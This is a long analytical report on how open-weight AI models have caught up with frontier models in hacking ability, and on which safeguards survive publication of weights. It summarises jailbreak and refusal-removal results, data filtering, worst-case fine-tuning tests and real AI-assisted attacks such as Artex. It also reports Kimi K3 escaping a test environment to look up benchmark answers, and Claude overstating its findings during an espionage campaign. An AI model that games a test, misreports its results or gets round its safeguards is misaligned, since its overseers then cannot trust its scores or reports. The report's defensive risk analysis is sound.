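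The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is similar. It combines four measurements and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale), which makes h about nine months (12 × ln 2 / 0.92). Half the weight in this estimate is on the cost of running a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. The estimate also leaves out cheaper hardware. Including the 1.3-fold yearly improvement that Tadepalli cites shortens h to seven months and raises the cost ratio to between 1.5 and 2.

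Other estimates of the yearly fall in training computation are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of ten times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

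| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Halving time h (months) | Cost ratio after 4 months | Cost ratio after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.8× | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10.9 |

MIRI's rate is the only one at which efficiency alone could close a tenfold gap within seven months. That rate depends on weights the author chose subjectively for different levels of ability. The median of the same data is 16 times a year, which would close only a fivefold gap in that time. The rate is also based on the Intelligence Index, on which open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they do on private tests.

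The faster estimates may also count gains from distillation as efficiency gains. Researchers usually count only the computation used to train the student, so the saving looks like the result of better methods, even though much of it depends on computation used to train the teacher. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

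So far the calculation has held the follower's budget fixed, but followers' budgets grow too. Suppose the leaders' training computation grows G-fold each year, efficiency improves E-fold, and a follower always has 1/k of the leaders' computation. The follower's lag in months is then

L = 12 · ln k / ln(G · E)

Bengio and colleagues put G at about 5, and Tadepalli puts E at 2.5. With these values, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computation (k = 10) is about 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the computation the follower needs to a third, the lag falls to just under six months.

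That is close to the lag in hacking tests, but all the inputs are rough, so the match could be partly luck. With these numbers, growth in computation accounts for 64% of the frontier's yearly progress and efficiency for 36%. Followers stay a steady distance behind mainly because they keep buying more computation. Epoch AI reached a similar view in April from different evidence, guessing that the gap in ability had stayed about the same because the gap in computation had.

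### What could widen the gap

Export controls could break that pattern by slowing the growth of Chinese companies' computation. If their computation grew threefold a year while the leaders' grew fivefold, a tenfold gap would become almost 17-fold after one year. In the calculation above, the 11-month lag would grow to about 13 months, and the six-month lag to eight.

In April Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies were building data centres that would each hold millions of chips, while China's chipmakers were behind. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". Chinese companies could still smuggle chips or rent them abroad through cloud services, and China's own chips could catch up in the longer run.

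A large developer may also gain more than a small one from the same method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the study's experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Even the largest of these runs was tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how much this effect favours a developer that trains with 10²⁶ operations over one that trains with 10²⁵.

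AI systems that help with research could give leaders a further advantage, since leaders have the best models and the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, such help made progress accelerate without any more chips or staff, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Followers also benefit from AI help. Z.ai, for example, used agents to build its training environments. But followers can run fewer agents because they have fewer chips.

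### How direct the evidence is

The evidence for post-training is the most direct because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model. Independent testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But the comparison explains only why GLM-5.3 beats its predecessor, not how Z.ai came so close to companies with far more computation.

Larger training runs have reliably produced better models, so the general role of computation is well supported. The size of the gap in computation is less certain because closed developers rarely disclose how much they use. The borrowing of published methods is documented, but nobody has measured how much time it saved. The evidence on harnesses consists mostly of single cases with favourable targets, and comparisons of models within one harness suggest that the model matters more than the harness.

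Lambert's explanation, faster release, has the least public evidence but would be the easiest to check. OpenAI and Anthropic know how long after training they released each of their models, and publishing those delays would show how much of the apparent catching up comes from differences in release time.

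## What changes when weights are published

Publishing a model's weights disables some of its safeguards immediately and lets users remove most of the others. An open-weight model can therefore be much easier to misuse than a closed model of similar ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

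### Which safeguards survive

Some safeguards belong to the service through which a developer offers its model. Others come from training and are part of the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Service | No effect on people who run their own copy |
| Monitoring for misuse | Service | No effect on people who run their own copy |
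| Filters on requests and answers | Service | Users can leave them out |
| Withdrawal or repair of the model | Service | No effect on existing copies |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Remain until someone removes them, which is cheap |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | Remains until someone teaches or supplies it, which can be expensive |

A filter is usually a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs. Developers can publish filters too, as Mistral did with its open-weight filter Shieldstral. A published filter helps a company that wants to build a safe product, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the filter.

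Any company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter and monitor how its customers use it, as Z.ai can on its own service, but these protections apply only to people who choose that host.

### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can stop hosting a model and delete its files from Hugging Face, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it and pass it on. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to prevent this.

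People can make a published model more capable after its release by building better harnesses, using more computation on each task or training it further. Z.ai, for example, more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through post-training alone. Few outsiders could match that effort, but another AI company might, and could then publish the result. A test on release day therefore tends to underestimate what a model will eventually be able to do.

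Publishing weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain, since the developer can still publish later. This reason is weaker if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, because withholding a second one then provides very little protection.

### How often open-weight models refuse

DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but not consistently, so the refusals barely affected the testing. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing when AISI had it attack simulated company networks. Faisal notes that AISI ran the model through an API and did not need to jailbreak or modify it.

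*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. With a simple bypass that worked across all these subjects, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

The two results probably differ because the testers presented the tasks differently. FAR.AI's requests were openly harmful, whereas security professionals routinely break into test networks with the owner's permission. The commands alone don't show whether the owner has given permission. Refusal training can therefore block an openly harmful request but still let the model use the same skill on a task that looks legitimate.

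Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems* that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. They estimate that thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI's researchers brought the refusal rate of their own open-weight model close to zero without reducing its general ability.

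Researchers have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove, and they often report that these refusals withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Harmless retraining, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can also weaken a safeguard by accident.

Closed models have weak refusals too. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every customer, and can still use filters and account bans if a fix fails.

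### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a refusal exposes an ability that the model already has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for some of them. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the milder version, a small language model then checked flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

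The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

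The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid another safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

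The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The text and test questions it relied on reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good data, not paying for computation.

Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied with the question. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the information. The tested models were about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, and the researchers had not trained them as chatbots or agents.

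OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Half of a large collection may be enough for a model to learn the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant material.

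O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. If so, filtering would do little to limit a model's ability to persuade or deceive. Persuasion mostly requires ordinary facts and arguments, and descriptions of lying appear in novels, news reports and histories, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

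### Why hacking is harder to filter

Hacking combines specialised knowledge, such as how a particular type of exploit works, with ordinary programming skill. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how much filtering can remove.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

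Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models as well:

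| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5 |

The unfiltered version scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, so odds are a fairer measure. Filtering cut the odds of solving a task by a little over half, from 9.5:1 to 4.3:1, but the released model's odds are still more than eight times K3's, which were 0.5:1.

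An attacker could also make up much of the difference by trying again. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the scores would imply a 54% chance of success per attempt without filtering and 43% with it. At 43%, an attacker would solve 89% of tasks within four attempts and 94% within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but a loss of 9.5 points is not a large barrier.

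The comparison also suggests that coding practice contributes a lot to hacking ability. The released model scored 48 points higher than K3 even though Moonshot had removed the security material it could identify. Moonshot may have missed some. It also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the filtering probably came too late to remove what K3 had learned about security in its first training run. Filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, might remove more, but nobody has published such a test for hacking on a model of this size.

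Deciding what to remove would also be harder for hacking than for weapons-related biology. A biology filter leaves nearly all programming text alone, but one for hacking would flag bug reports, security patches and networking manuals, which also teach a model to write safe code. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. A stricter filter would also make the model less useful to defenders, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that gets little attention.

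According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. On Moonshot's internal test, the filter met a stricter standard by keeping the released model from overtaking DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, as the unfiltered version would have. But a standard based on other models loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger one. If every developer stays just behind the current leader, all of their models can still become more dangerous each year. Outsiders also can't check the comparison with V4.1-Flash, because the test is internal.

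### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained private copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

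The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, OpenAI's closed model from earlier that year, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it stayed below o3. Without hints, it solved none of five simulated networks. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

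Removing gpt-oss's refusals could not improve its hacking, because it had never refused hacking tasks. Most of its failures came from trouble working independently, such as managing time poorly and abandoning good approaches too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in hacking or biology. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create a known threat.

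This test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it probably underestimated the worst case for hacking, because the training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. GLM-5.3's large gains show that a wider range of exercises can improve hacking ability much more, at least for a newer model. OpenAI also compared its altered model with unaltered open-weight competitors, which made gpt-oss look like a larger advance over them than it was.

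METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one, a request for clear criteria for the "High" level, as only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

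The review also did not cover the possibility that a well-funded company might retrain the model extensively for a legitimate purpose and publish the new weights. This would give everyone an ability that few could have developed themselves. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider this scenario.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Moonshot's October comparison measures how much ability the company removed, but not how much an attacker could restore. Moonshot could test that by retraining the released model on security tasks and seeing how quickly the lost 9.5 points return.

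### Releasing weights in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to selected testers or through its own service, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The German account *GLM-5.3* explains that it did so because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August, after what it called two weeks of comprehensive extra safety evaluation.

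The delay gave Z.ai's security partners two weeks with the model before attackers could download it, though it did not remove the dangerous skill, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits later showed. It also gave Z.ai time to reconsider. This is the main advantage of a staged release, but only if the developer is willing to cancel when the results are bad. A company that has promised weights by a certain date, and whose rivals are about to publish theirs, has strong reasons to go ahead.

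Moonshot planned a similar interval for K3.1 Pro, offering the model through its service on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. FAR.AI published its bypass on 9 November. If testers find such a weakness during the interval, the developer can fix it before releasing the weights. But the fix mainly protects the hosted service, since people with the weights can remove refusals anyway. The interval is better spent finding out what the model can do once it stops refusing.

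A two-week first stage may be too short to reveal a model's problem behaviour before the developer publishes its weights. Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July. In August, according to Constantin, K3 came under scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A longer first stage might have revealed this behaviour while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

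A licence can set conditions on a model's use, but they restrict only people who obey them. The Chinese report *GLM-5.3* states that Z.ai requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement could influence a large cloud company, but it does not apply to smaller hosts or to anyone running a private copy.

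Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to share a model without giving users all of its weights in usable form. A developer could keep some of the network's layers on its own servers, but the user's computer would then have to contact those servers for every token, which is slow. Attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also encrypt the model, but current methods are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Tying a model to approved chips would require secure hardware that many smaller developers could not afford.

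## Who can use these capabilities, and who has

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few people own a computer that can run it. Someone who wants a capable model for an attack can rent the hardware, pay a company that already runs the model, settle for a smaller model at home, or use a closed service under a false name. The choice affects the price and, more importantly, who can see the attack and who can stop it.

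### Four routes to a capable model

| Route | Cost | Skill needed | Who could trace the user | Who could cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight model on rented chips | About $24 an hour for GLM-5.2 | High | The owner of the chips, who normally can't see the requests | The owner of the chips, until the user rents others |
| Open-weight model run by a host | About $1 to $46 per long run | Low | The host | That host only |
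| Small open-weight model at home | A gaming computer and electricity | Moderate | No supplier | Nobody |
| Closed model through a false, stolen or resold account | About $85 per long run at list price | Low, apart from getting past the safeguards | The developer, the cloud company or the reseller | Any of the three |

GLM-5.2 takes up 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, so it fits on a server with eight 141-gigabyte AI chips. Renting that server at $3 per chip-hour costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs two such servers even at half a byte per weight, which doubles the cost. One server can work on many tasks at once, so renting one suits a group that attacks constantly better than a person who attacks occasionally.

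If the cloud company ends the contract, the customer still has the model weights and can rent chips elsewhere. A group that owns its chips can run the model without a cloud company.

For occasional use, paying a host by the token is much cheaper than running an open-weight model yourself. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time cost $0.28 each with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

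A successful attack on AISI's newer ranges cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Martin. If that covers only the successful runs, an attacker would pay more, because most runs fail. K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the Doing Life range, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost about $140. On the harder version, where it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, each success would cost about $420. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

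Several companies may host the same model, so a customer whom one host bans can open an account with another.

Running a small model at home leaves no record with any supplier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. If that lag still holds, models as good as the frontier models of April 2026, when hacking ability jumped, should run on home computers by April 2027.

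For hacking, that date may be too early, because Epoch AI's finding is about general performance and small models seem to struggle most with long tasks. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion weights at half a byte each, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2 has. The small Qwen model that Niels Provos tried could not run his workflow for finding flaws. Phishing requires a much less capable model, and local models were enough for the German university trial.

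Closed services offer the best models, but attackers have to get past identity checks and filters. Some attackers steal other customers' access instead. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation into groups with links to China that stole credentials for AI models on a large scale. The groups used models billed to the stolen accounts to look for more credentials. In a case like this, the developer's logs initially point to the victim of the theft rather than the attacker.

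### What each kind of attacker gains

British assessments have long predicted more attacks of familiar kinds. In an early assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. In the next, which looked ahead to 2027, it judged that intrusions would almost certainly become more frequent and intense. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. How much this helps an attacker depends on the capabilities they already had.

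Lone offenders usually start with the least skill, so AI models can give them abilities they never had, as well as do some of their work. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a single hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. It wrote that attackers could not simply ask open-weight models to carry out a whole campaign, but that these models were speeding up the work of experts.

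Criminal groups already have skilled people, so AI mostly gives them scale. Suppose a group has four hackers who each need 20 hours to break into a company. Together they can break into eight companies in a 40-hour week. If AI agents take over nine-tenths of the work, they can break into 80. The group's income would probably not rise tenfold, because it would still have to find victims worth attacking, negotiate ransoms and launder money.

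There is some evidence of this effect. Amazon found that smaller groups were running several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not have managed before. Trend Micro, a security company, tracks a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with an AI agent helping at every stage, from breaking in to moving between machines.

States gain the least new ability, since the strongest already employ specialists and hold exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about, but they can run more operations with the same staff. A spy agency that uses an American company's service reveals its targets to that company, which makes open weights more attractive. A government can easily afford the $17,000 a month that a private copy of GLM-5.2 costs.

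A better model matters less in fraud and political persuasion. A lone scammer with a small local model can write convincing emails but still needs people's addresses and a way to collect the money. Established criminal groups have both. A government that wants to influence voters may already control media outlets or networks of accounts, which help it reach an audience more than a stronger model would.

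### Attacks from 2025 to summer 2026

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent requests to a copy of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands the model returned.

The LameHug malware shows that a state-linked group was using an open-weight model by mid-2025, though the model handled only a small part of the attack. The attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off their access. They may have done so because a 32-billion-parameter model would have been hard to hide inside malware.

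A much more ambitious case followed four months later, this time with a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework built around Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The framework split attacks into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which carried them out without direct human involvement. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

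Claude also sometimes overstated what it had found, so a human still had to check the results, and the campaign was less automatic than it was designed to be. The group accepted the risk of using an American service, presumably because Claude was better at long tasks than any model it could run privately.

The attack on Taiwan's government took place in July 2026 and became public in August. According to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the Israeli company Dream found that up to eight AI agents worked together over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The attack also reached the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

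Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream described a system that decided what to do next without human intervention and changed its approach when something blocked it. Taiwan's digital ministry described an operation that combined conventional hacking with agents such as OpenClaw. Dream sells AI security products and has an interest in a more dramatic account than the ministry does. The ministry said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

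Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Internal documents linked to the attack were written in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, which led outside experts to suspect a Chinese group. The ministry confirmed only that the attack came from overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

Reports say the attackers used "open-source AI agents", but that doesn't mean the underlying model was open-weight. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that can run closed models as well as open-weight ones. Dream did not name the model in the coverage of its findings, so the Taiwan attack isn't evidence about open-weight models.

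### Artex

By autumn, many attacks involved the same kind of software. Artex is a harness for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with the owner's permission. A user describes a goal in words, and AI agents carry it out with little further help. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026.

Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the FBI's alert of 13 November. Criminals had used Artex to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms. Another attack affected customers of the software company ConnectWise and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the use of Artex against ConnectWise to Chinese state-backed hackers. Some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access.

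Artex can run Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi models. Investigators analysed copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the FBI, attackers use these models because they are cheap and capable enough, and because they show no visible guardrails when the user presents an attack as a penetration test.

These attackers did not wait for the best open-weight model. They used Flash, from the cheap end of DeepSeek's range, when they could have chosen Kimi K3. This supports Albert Ziegler's point that a model's usefulness for the job matters more than its rank. Most of the targets did not require frontier ability, so the lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a poor guide to when this kind of attack becomes practical.

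Li said that malicious actors had abused his tool. He denied responsibility for their crimes and removed the tool from GitHub in October. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. In early November, researchers at the security company Censys counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers, but many more panels are probably behind firewalls.

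The FBI's alert that autumn coincided with outages at Microsoft 365, American banks and the US aviation authority. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of these outages to Artex, and some had ordinary technical causes.

On 5 December the FBI followed up with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It reported largely automated campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" refers to AI agents like those Artex runs, not to a system that surpasses people at everything.

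### The NCSC's November report

The NCSC published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining tools built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex was the most prominent tool, and the NCSC named five others.

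Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools added nothing that a typical attacker could not already obtain. But the way attackers worked had changed. Agents search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run, so within minutes they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected system that people might have overlooked for years. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

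The FBI put more emphasis on skill, warning that people with minimal technical expertise could now run complex operations against several targets. The two agencies may have had different people in mind. A tool that gives experienced criminals no new abilities can still let beginners do what those criminals already could. But neither agency has published evidence on how many of the attackers were beginners, so the size of the effect on beginners is unknown.

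Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less certain that attacks were rising. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers use AI mainly to find old weaknesses faster, since that would cause more incidents without any exploitation of the new flaws.

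The agents are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Detection helps only defenders who can respond in time, and the FBI noted that Artex works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers prepared for months, partly through fake job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool.

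The Binance hack involved one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the attackers did not need a capable model of their own to carry out the most expensive theft of the autumn. Companies that give AI agents access to sensitive systems create this risk whether the underlying model is open or closed.

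### How often the model is known

The table lists eight attacks involving AI that have become public since July 2025. It leaves out other known cases, such as the one in Mexico.

| Made public | Target | Attacker | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ukrainian government bodies | Russian state-linked group | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight, hosted) |
| November 2025 | About 30 organisations | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude (closed) |
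| 2026 | At least 14 companies | One hacker | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) |
| August 2026 | Taiwan's government | Unconfirmed, suspected Chinese | None |
| October 2026 | European Commission | Unconfirmed | None (Artex) |
| Autumn 2026 | South Korean financial firms | Unnamed criminals | None (Artex) |
| Autumn 2026 | ConnectWise customers | Chinese state-backed group | None (Artex) |
| Autumn 2026 | Binance | North Korea | None (Binance's own AI tool) |

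The accounts above name a model in only three of these eight cases, and in two of those it was closed. Eight selected cases are far too few to estimate what share of attackers use each kind of model. Victims often can't tell which model was used, because only commands reach their systems, and several models could have written the same ones.

Abuse of closed models is also more likely to be documented, because their developers can see it. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign on its own service and could read the attackers' requests. Nobody has a comparable log for a private copy of GLM-5.2, so investigators usually learn which model an attacker used only if they obtain the attacker's files. The hacker who attacked 14 companies, for example, launched his attacks from a compromised machine, and the research group OALABS received a copy of his working folder.

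Unequal detection rates could make open-weight models look like the minority choice among attackers even when most attackers use them. Suppose 100 attackers use closed services and 300 use private copies of open-weight models. If closed developers catch and publicise 10% of their abusers, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the open-weight cases, the public record will contain ten closed cases and six open-weight ones.

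Part of the imbalance is probably real, though. Closed models were clearly better at long attacks in 2025, and an attacker with a working account had little reason to use anything else. The reason to prefer closed models weakened as open-weight models improved during 2026.

The FBI's analysis of Artex is the best evidence about what attackers use now, because investigators examined the attackers' own systems rather than a developer's logs. It still probably overstates how much attackers in general use Chinese models. Artex comes from China, its early users may have preferred models they already knew, and investigators could examine only the copies they found.

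The analysis also doesn't show how the attackers accessed DeepSeek's models. They could have run downloaded copies, but the low price that attracted them suggests that many paid a host by the token. The makers of LameHug had also relied on a host. If the attackers did too, DeepSeek or another host could have read their requests and closed their accounts. Stricter hosts would stop some of these attackers and make others pay more, though the most determined could still switch to running their own copies.

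## How much time defenders get

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to it at building exploits. In the 143 days between those dates, defenders found thousands of flaws but fixed them much more slowly. AI speeds up finding flaws far more than it speeds up installing the fixes on every computer that needs them.

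### Preparation time and adaptation buffers

Preparation time is how long defenders have to act before a frontier capability reaches open-weight models. It is close to what Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

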